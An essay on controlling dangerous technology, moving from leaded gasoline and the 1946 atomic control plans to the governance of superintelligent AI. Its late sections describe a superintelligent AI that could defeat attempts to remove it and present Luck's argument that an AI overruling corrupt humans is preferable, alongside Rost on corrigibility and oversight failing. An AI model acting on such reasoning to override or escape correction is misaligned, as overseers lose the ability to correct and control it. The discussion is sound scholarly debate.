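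Midgley told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could reduce engine knock. Company papers show he knew this was false. He had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and a blend with 10 to 20 percent ethyl alcohol matched leaded gasoline. In September 1925 a Standard Oil executive wrote to Kettering that benzol blends equaled or outperformed leaded gasoline. Kovarik concludes that the partners chose lead for the profit. A stronger argument for lead than Midgley's was that much less of it was needed. Americans were burning about 12 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so even a 10 percent alcohol blend would have required 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol, compared with roughly 9 million gallons of tetraethyl lead.

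### Warnings, deaths and the conference of 1925

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alice Hamilton, later of Harvard, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a study of Illinois workers. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that leaded gasoline could be "a serious menace to the public health" and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets.

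Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* uses government files to trace how officials responded to the warning. One official opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for the data. The Surgeon General then asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley answered that the companies had given it serious thought but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

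GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. A contract revised in 1924 gave the Ethyl Corporation the right to approve anything the bureau published. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case a letter reached the newspapers.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died within days. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Workers had also died at the DuPont and GM plants. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the death toll at 17 or more, while the figures in his 2005 article add up to at least 19. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, although he had recently taken a long vacation to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau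 of Mines announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Hamilton and other critics objected that the experimenters in the bureau's animal tests had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel.

Ethyl suspended sales in early May 1925, and on May 20 Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought the two sides together in Washington. He told them at the start that no federal law allowed his agency to restrict the product, even if it proved harmful.

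Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that would save petroleum, which many people then expected to run short. DuPont's W. F. Harrington admitted workers had died, but said one plant had since made about 1.75 million pounds without a serious illness. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, whose listeners did not know he was also a consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have revealed any poisonings among the public.

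Hamilton replied that a company might control conditions in a factory, but nobody could control them across a country. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly all cars would use leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. A doctor who had treated 39 Bayway workers reported that some were excreting lead without symptoms. He wanted the fuel kept off the market until somebody proved it safe. Harrington had a fair answer to the deaths in the plants, but neither he nor Hayhurst had an answer to Henderson's prediction, because 27 months is a short trial for a poison that accumulates over years.

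The conference asked for a committee of seven scientists, who examined 252 men in Ohio. They compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline with others who did not, and with industrial workers known to breathe lead dust. In January 1926 they reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that rules controlled how the fuel was distributed and used. The study included no children, and its drivers had used the fuel for only about two years. The committee recognized the problem, warned that wider use might cause chronic disease, and urged the Surgeon General to continue the research with money from Congress. The government let the research lapse, and sales resumed that year.

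One committee member, Reid Hunt, had tentatively estimated that people would breathe air with about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. City air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram, at least fifty times his estimate.

### The Kehoe standard

Robert Kehoe, a young physician hired by GM in 1924 to study the hazards in its plant, promised the conference that Ethyl would stop selling the additive if anyone showed "an actual hazard". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material because of an opinion. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces how this position shaped the next four decades. Under the Kehoe standard, a product stays on sale without restriction until somebody shows that it causes harm.

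The standard has some merit, since regulators who act on every suspicion will ban many harmless things. But it works only if someone has the freedom and money to look for the harm. The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe called the laboratory "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead.

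The historian Alan Loeb, whom Nriagu quotes, pointed out that the standard protected Ethyl whether or not lead was harmful. If lead was harmless, the company had been right, and if it was harmful, proving it would take many years, during which the company kept the profits and the public bore the risk. This is lag through interest, and in this case the company that gained from the uncertainty was also in charge of reducing it.

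Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, and found that the body came to excrete about as much as it took in. He concluded that people had always absorbed some lead naturally and could cope with it. He considered lead harmless to adults below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL), and he thought the public's levels were well below that. The threshold was of some use to factory doctors, but Kehoe defined poisoning by symptoms a doctor could detect in an examination, so his research could not show whether smaller doses made it harder for a child to learn.

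In January 1959 a committee met at the request of the U.S. Public Health Service to consider letting refiners raise the maximum dose of tetraethyl lead by a third. Its members prepared partly by reading the reports of 1925 and 1926. The amount of lead in American gasoline rose from about 100,000 tons a year in the early 1950s to more than 270,000 by the early 1970s.

### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution after trying to measure the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so scientists can use the lead in a meteorite to calculate its age. But Patterson's samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. He developed extremely clean laboratory methods to keep it out, and these also let him tell natural lead from pollution.

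According to Caltech, Clair Patterson estimated in 1965 that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter, about 1/2,000 of the level in cities. Measurements of Arctic ice later confirmed that recent layers held far more lead than old ones.

Kehoe had found lead in everyone he tested and inferred that it was natural. Patterson's figures suggested that everyone was contaminated. If so, a typical level of lead was not evidence of a safe one, and studies that compared people with more and less exposure had no unexposed group. Kehoe, who reviewed Patterson's paper before publication, recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both testified at the same Senate hearings in 1966. Patterson lost research funding over his stand, and oil industry members of a Caltech board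 pressed his dean to dismiss him.

Patterson had measured people's exposure to lead, but not whether it was hurting them. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, looked for injury in children who seemed healthy. Lead leaves the blood within weeks, but teeth store it for years, so he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren near Boston. They compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. In results published in 1979, the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests after the researchers adjusted for family background. This group also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, reported more behavior problems among children with more lead.

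None of these children had clinical signs of poisoning, and the official threshold for concern was then 60 µg/dL, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. Unmeasured differences between the families could explain the result of a single study, but a 1990 analysis of twelve later studies also found that lead impaired children's thinking at levels far below that threshold. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl later suggested a second inquiry. Both inquiries ended in his favor.

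Ignorance explains only part of the delay. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) says that refiners began using lead partly because people were "ignorant" of its dangers. This is fair for small doses, since according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* there was no convincing evidence before 1979 that they lowered IQ. But the companies had warnings in 1922 and deaths in their own plants by 1924, and they arranged to control the research that might have settled the matter sooner.

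### The American phasedown

The first large cuts in lead began before Needleman published his study, and their purpose was to protect catalytic converters. These use platinum to help turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones, but lead ruins the platinum. Converters were carmakers' best way to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required them to cut three other exhaust pollutants by 90 percent. GM had introduced leaded gasoline, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed drivers to switch to unleaded. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required most filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974, and new cars with converters had fuel inlets that fit only unleaded nozzles.

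The EPA also ordered refineries to reduce the lead in the rest of their gasoline. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 an appeals court panel threw out the rules as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before it acted. The ruling ended the Kehoe standard's legal force, at least for gasoline. After several postponements, the limits took effect in October 1979.

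| From | Limit in grams of lead per gallon | Trading and banking |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, averaged over all gasoline (0.8 for the first year if a refinery made more unleaded); 0.8 to 2.65 for small refineries | None |
| November 1982 | 1.1 in leaded gasoline; 2.15 to 2.65 over all gasoline for very small refineries | Trading within each size group |
| July 1983 | 1.1 in leaded gasoline for everyone | Trading among all refineries |
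| January 1985 | 1.1 | Refineries may also bank unused rights |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Same |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Refineries may use or buy only rights banked in 1985 |
| January 1988 | 0.1 | None |
| January 1996 | Ban on lead in gasoline for road vehicles | None |

In 1982 the EPA raised the lead limit from 0.5 to 1.1 grams per gallon, but the new rule was stricter because it applied only to leaded gasoline, while the old limit was an average over all the gasoline a refinery produced. Under the old limit, a refinery whose output was 70 percent unleaded could put 1.67 grams in each leaded gallon.

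This step surprised almost everyone. When the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules in August 1981, all sides expected it to weaken them, according to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*. New health evidence made weakening them difficult. Several large refiners had also changed their minds, because they had already bought equipment to make low-lead gasoline and stood to gain if their small competitors lost their exemptions.

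### How refineries traded lead

Trading offered the small refiners some relief. Each quarter, a refinery received lead rights equal to the limit multiplied by the number of leaded gallons it made, and it could sell any it did not use.

Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline a quarter with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit falls to 0.5. Each uses 110 million grams and now has rights to only 50 million. Replacing lead costs the newer refinery 1 cent a gram and the older one 4 cents. The newer refinery therefore removes 40 million grams more than it has to and sells the rights to the older one for 2.5 cents a gram.

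| | Newer refinery | Older refinery | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead removed without trading (million grams) | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Cost without trading | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Lead removed with trading (million grams) | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Cost of removing it | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Payment for rights | Receives $1.0 million | Pays $1.0 million | 0 |
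| Final cost with trading | 0 | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

Each refinery saves $0.6 million, and the same amount of lead comes out of the gasoline. For real refineries, each additional gram of lead costs more to replace, so they would trade until replacing the next gram cost both the same.

Banking did the same thing over time. A refinery that used less lead than allowed in 1985 could save the unused rights and use them while it adapted to the 0.1 gram limit. The EPA had forecast that banking 9.1 billion grams would save up to $226 million. Refineries banked 10.6 billion, so Newell and Rogers think the actual savings were higher. Banking also reduced lead use in 1985 but increased it in 1986 and 1987.

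Refineries traded about 7 percent of their lead rights in the third quarter of 1983 and more than half by the second quarter of 1987. Newell and Rogers cite estimates that the whole program saved hundreds of millions of dollars and that the cost of finding and negotiating with trading partners prevented only about a tenth of worthwhile trades. The EPA did not collect prices systematically, so the savings estimate depends on scattered reports of what refiners paid.

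Cheating and honest mistakes were common. Because rights depended on output, anyone who diluted leaded gasoline could create some. A filling station that added 10 gallons of alcohol to 90 gallons of gasoline at the 1.1 gram limit had 100 gallons containing 99 grams of lead. The limit allowed 110 grams, so the station could sell rights to the other 11. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but some 600 of these blenders had joined by early 1986, and their reports were full of errors. Some participants claimed rights for gasoline they had never made, and the false rights could change hands several times before anyone noticed. The agency began auditing suspect refineries in 1985. In 1987 alone it proposed penalties of more than $54 million, about three times the total from its earlier checks of refinery reports. Still, the blenders provided a cheap way to reduce lead, using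 alcohol, which Midgley had passed over in the 1920s.

### What trading did and what converters did

Catalytic converters did more than the limits on refineries to remove lead from gasoline. New cars with converters needed unleaded gasoline, so lead use would have fallen even without the limits as old cars were scrapped. Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 percent of the reduction from 1979 to 1988 to the limits, or a little over half a million tons of lead. The limits brought lead use in 1981 down to a level it would otherwise have reached around 1987. For a child born in 1981, those six years covered the ages at which lead does the most damage.

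Trading deserves even less credit, because the limits determined how much lead refineries could use, and trading mainly reduced the cost of meeting them. It may have mattered more politically, since it gave small refiners a way to comply and let the administration present a stricter rule as a market reform.

Several conditions helped the trading program work. Refiners could measure lead exactly, and the EPA could check their figures against the additive makers' sales. There were few refineries, and the worst trouble began when hundreds of blenders joined them. It also mattered little which refinery used the lead, since drivers burned the gasoline elsewhere. Above all, the limit was binding. Otherwise, no refinery would have paid for the right to use lead.

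The incentives were also narrower than those of boiler insurance, in which the insurer paid when a boiler burst. Refiners did not pay for the IQ that children lost to lead, and they got the rights to use lead up to the limit for free. They gained by removing lead, which protected children only because the EPA had set the limit low enough. Ethyl's incentives never changed, and it and the other additive makers opposed the phasedown to the end.

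### Blood lead, lost IQ and the end of leaded gasoline

Average blood lead in American children under six fell from about 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, according to Kovarik. Some of that decline came from reducing lead in paint and food cans. The effect of gasoline is clearer in Shanghai, because blood lead dropped soon after the city began phasing out leaded gasoline in 1997. The share of its children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8 percent that year to 25.7 percent in 1998, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

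McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost because of childhood lead exposure. They used blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For earlier years, which had no such surveys, they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from how it had varied with gasoline sales between 1976 and 1993. They then used results from several countries to convert blood lead into lost IQ. The estimated total was 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. People born from 1966 to 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

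The estimate covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, although gasoline was the largest for most of the period. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) attributes all 824 million IQ points to gasoline, which overstates the study's finding. Researchers have also argued about the conversion from blood lead to IQ. In *Lead and IQ in Children*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) defend the conversion against a former collaborator who doubted the effect in children whose blood lead never reached 10 µg/dL. That dispute matters less for the worst-affected generation, because about three-quarters of Americans born from 1966 to 1975 had levels above 15 µg/dL.

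Governments agreed at a 2002 United Nations summit in South Africa to phase out leaded gasoline worldwide, but many were slow to do it. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* lists uncertainty about the alternatives to lead and their cost among the main obstacles. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

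## The 1946 plan for a single international owner of atomic energy

An effective steamboat law took 36 years and removing lead from gasoline took longer, but officials addressed the control of atomic energy much sooner. In 1944, a year before American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union. By June 1946 the United States had proposed that an international body take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, and had offered to eventually give up its own bombs. The plan never took effect. Ignorance of the harm cannot explain the failure, because people around the world knew what had happened to the two cities. The plan also raised a question that boilers and gasoline had not: how to make a body strong enough to protect everyone from the bomb without letting it rule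 them.

### Why inspection looked too weak

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee handed the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

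The consultants unanimously gave up the plan they had begun with, the obvious one at the time, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Producing atomic power and making bombs involve nearly the same steps for most of the way. A country pursuing either one mines and refines uranium. It may then enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, or use it in a reactor that makes plutonium. An inspector at a legal plant would therefore have to find out what its owners intended.

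The practical problems were just as bad. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students worked. Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Good scientists would not want the job, and the consultants compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind in the field, and might fail to recognize a factory that used a process they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbor of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

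### One owner from the mine onward

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, so an inspector would not have to prove what they planned to do with the ore.

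If only the Authority may mine uranium, an unlisted mine is proof of a violation, and inspectors who find one can alert other countries long before there is a bomb. When countries have only promised not to build bombs, a government can say that the ore is for a power station, and inspectors have to track the ore for years to learn whether that is true.

Physics and geology made this seem possible. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. Experts also believed that rich uranium ores occurred in few places. One was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 percent uranium (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

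Barnard and colleagues did not want the Authority to own everything. They divided the field roughly as follows.

| Only the Authority | Countries and companies, under light controls |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
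| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

The Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power, because its dangerous reactors would generate about one kilowatt while making the fuel for each kilowatt of safe power. If a government seized the fuel from a licensed power reactor, it might need two or three years to make a few bombs, and other countries could use that time to respond.

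Denaturing meant mixing nuclear fuel with another form of the same element, which was supposed to make the fuel unusable in bombs but still usable for power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and several scientists criticized the idea soon after the report came out. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it was speculative and has not worked out since. This was a serious flaw because, if national power reactors held fuel that could go into bombs, the Authority would have had to run those reactors too or rely on the inspections that its designers distrusted.

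The consultants also tried to limit the Authority's power. It might have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court before entering a suspicious site where it had no right of access. A part of the United Nations would oversee the Authority, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, with at most a token guard. A government could therefore seize the plants on its own soil, but its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.

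### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and conservatives, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it in several ways. Five days after he presented the plan, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his own.

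| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 14, 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 19, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | Private companies run them, under license or inspection | No international owner |
| Early steps | The Authority surveys raw materials and takes control of them | The Soviet Union reveals its resources first | Countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months |
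| American bombs | The US gives them up at a late stage, with no date | The US gives them up once controls are in place | The US destroys them at the start |
| Punishment | Other countries respond as they see fit | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | None on atomic matters | Stays |

Baruch put most of his effort into the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block its decisions. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with critics at the time that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which other countries could make with or without a vote.

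The order of steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium resources. Baruch's first step would have made the Soviet Union disclose both while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

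### Why the talks failed

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, but the talks continued. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress). The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

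Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where Soviet targets were. Joseph Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials thought the bomb was too useful to give up. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks and continued them for propaganda, and the Soviet government also used them that way.

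American overconfidence made a deal seem less urgent. Wu describes a wartime meeting at which officials discussed how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated three to four years, and Groves thought twenty was more likely, but the Soviet Union did it in four. Wu also faults the United States for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer's later description of the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

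The delay therefore came from self-interest, driven partly by fear. Neither government wanted to move first, and no legislature had the authority to bind both. The world's stock of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe study the episode for lessons about artificial intelligence (AI). They find that fear of a technology can quickly turn radical proposals into official policy, but that much of the support is shallow or cynical and disappears when the terms require sacrifices. They also warn against relying too heavily on a single case, for which most of the evidence is American. Governments owned the early atomic industry, while private companies build most AI. Nuclear tests and fuel plants are easier to detect than work on AI, and there may never be an equivalent of Hiroshima to show people the danger of AI in advance. One difference favors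 international control of AI, since the great powers knew less about one another in 1946 than in 2021 and their interests were more directly opposed.

### Inspection after all

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share reactor technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 and which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of the 1946 Authority. By then geologists had found so much uranium that owning every mine was no longer practical.

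The IAEA uses measures known as safeguards to check nuclear material, but it doesn't own the material. A country declares what it has, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 850. It should have 250 left. If inspectors find only 242, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the agency considers enough for one bomb.

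This works well for small amounts and for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count. But if a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms even if nobody had stolen anything. The consultants of 1946 were right that a legal plant gives good cover for an illegal purpose.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but let the five countries that had already tested such weapons keep them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they visited regularly. Governments responded in 1997 with a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Satellites and air sampling have also made it harder to hide a plant. Atoms for Peace had mixed results, and Summerscales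 names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology before they built weapons.

Partial control still seems to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because alliances and the cost of a weapons program also kept countries from building bombs.

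### Protection and domination

While only the United States had the bomb, other countries had little protection except American restraint. Barnard and colleagues openly acknowledged that others could find no security "except the security that resides in our own peaceful purposes" or in secret programs of their own. That restraint was not guaranteed. Several American generals favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war.

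The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. In his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. Because the capacity to interfere is enough, a party can dominate others without ever using it.

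A slave whose kind master never gives him an order can go where he likes and work when he likes, but only because the master allows it. Nothing protects him if the master wakes up angry one morning, so even in a good year he has to watch the master's moods and avoid giving offense. Pettit says this slave is not free, because freedom requires that nobody hold such power over him. Defining freedom as the absence of interference would mean calling him free.

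Pettit argues that a government can tax people and stop them from doing things without dominating them, provided they can contest its decisions effectively. By that standard, the Authority proposed in 1946 looks fairly good on paper, since it would have had a charter, an overseer and a court. The Baruch Plan looked worse to the Soviet Union, because the United States and its allies had most of the votes in the body that would have punished violations. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation predicted that any controlling organization would in reality probably be American. Keeping the veto would have protected the Soviet Union from such a majority, but it would also have let a great power that broke the rules block its own punishment by the United Nations.

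### Sparrow's argument and a reply

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. Many researchers hope to make such a system friendly, so that it would care about human welfare. Sparrow thinks this would not be enough. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out his argument in steps, which in slightly simpler form are these:

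1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Friendliness might seem to defeat the fourth step, and Sparrow considers three ways it could do so. First, the AI might interfere only when this was good for people, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Second, it might ask people what they wanted and do it. Citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening to them, but a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it. Third, engineers might build the AI so that it could never want to act against people. Sparrow grants that a machine that truly could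 not harm human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build one, and he worries that its fixed idea of people's interests would diverge from their own.

Luck replies that the same argument would imply people should wish God did not exist, since an all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in human choices without permission. Many believers, and some nonbelievers, would reject that conclusion. Luck also questions Sparrow's doubt that a machine unable to form certain desires would really be an agent. Most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than full agents.

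Luck mainly disputes the first step. In one thought experiment, people grow corrupt and decide to wipe out every other civilization in the galaxy. If their AI cannot act against their interests, the attack goes ahead, but if it can overrule them, it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second outcome and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them for the right reasons. In a more familiar case, parents hold power over their children that the children cannot effectively contest, and few people would want to abolish it.

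The galactic example shows that domination can be the lesser evil, but Luck assumes that the AI judges correctly. The people in that future would see only that a machine had overruled them, whether it had judged rightly or wrongly. Parents are also a weaker example than they seem, because courts can take children away from them and children grow up. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

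Another objection is to Pettit's definition itself. Any ten neighbors could together overpower one person, yet nobody calls them that person's masters. A defender of Pettit can answer that the police and other neighbors would probably stop them. This answer works only where someone else is strong enough to step in, so it does not apply to a superintelligent AI.

### When the controller knows far more

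Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether such an AI could hold even a limited public office. Rost argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow a minister's reasons or at least judge the results. Rost draws six conditions for acceptable authority from these theories and from AI safety research, and finds that four fail structurally when the gap in ability is vast.

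Better institutions might repair two of the four failures. They would have to ensure that the authority holds up under stress and that it acts only where lower levels of government cannot, which is hard to enforce when it is better than they are at everything. The other two failures need new theory. On one influential view, authority is legitimate only if citizens can understand the reasons for its decisions, and here they could not. They also could not escape domination, because the gap between them and the authority would be permanent. Rost does not count accountability or corrigibility (people's ability to correct the system or shut it down) among the four, but whether anyone can build a system that accepts correction even when it could resist remains an open research question.

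Rost also finds that the checks weaken together. A legislature, a court and an auditor can check a central bank separately, so one may catch a mistake that another misses. But if nobody can understand what the bank is doing, all three fail at once, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. Rost's analysis is conceptual and its standard is high, since an institution must meet all six conditions and existing institutions do not do so perfectly. Even so, it reveals a danger in the 1946 plan. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to know more about atomic energy than anyone else so that nobody could fool it, but that knowledge would also have made the Authority harder for others to check. They hoped to avoid this by hiring staff from many countries and encouraging universities and companies to do their own research.

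### Surveillance, defense and scarce materials

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for more control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been useful and some have done both good and harm, but one day people may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if people had been able to make them at home from common materials. They turned out to need rare materials and huge plants, but nobody knew this before the physicists did their work. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues had similarly written that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron.

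If a million people can make such a weapon and one in a million of them uses it each year, the world suffers about one catastrophe a year. Police who stop 99 out of 100 attempts reduce this to about one a century, which is still too many if each one kills millions. Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball might require policing that stops almost every attempt, as well as global governance to stop states from doing the same damage. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He does not recommend building such a system now, and he recognizes that it could help a tyrant. But anyone who rules it out in all circumstances has to accept that some inventions would be fatal.

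Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail than watch everyone who might attempt one. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argues for speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. A good air filter protects people whether a new virus came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. Nobody has to decide in advance who is dangerous, and there is no central office for a tyrant to capture. Many small groups can also work on defenses without asking permission.

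This works only where a defense exists. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defense against atomic weapons, and the missile defenses built since then are still not adequate against a large attack. Besides defense, Buterin suggested in 2025 requiring large AI computers to get regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running, so that the world could slow AI in an emergency. Each signature would work for all the computers or for none, so the signers could not shut down only their enemies' computers.

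Controls on scarce materials fall between these two approaches. Inspectors who guard plutonium do not need to watch every physicist, and most people never notice them. This is the best argument for what Barnard and colleagues proposed, and much of their plan survives in IAEA safeguards. But such controls work only while the material is scarce. Uranium ore turned out to be common, so owning the mines would have protected people less than Barnard and colleagues expected. Enriched uranium and plutonium are still hard to make, so safeguards concentrate on them.

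### Control that people can contest

The 1946 plan failed partly because governments would not give up control, and protection often does require making people do things they do not want to do. But control does not have to mean domination. The Environmental Protection Agency interfered with the Ethyl Corporation's business when it limited lead in gasoline, but first it had to defend its reasons before judges it had not chosen. The limits made children safer, even though the agency could not do whatever it liked to Ethyl.

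Contesting a decision takes time, though, and the lead case took years, which would be far too long if a bomb had been stolen. One solution is to let the controller act at once, with its order lapsing unless it can justify the order to a court within days. This assumes that the judges can understand the case and that the controller will obey them, assumptions that Sparrow and Rost doubt would hold for a superintelligent AI.

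A few tests help distinguish a protector from a master, whether it is an international authority, a government that can hold back an AI model, or an AI system that holds power itself.

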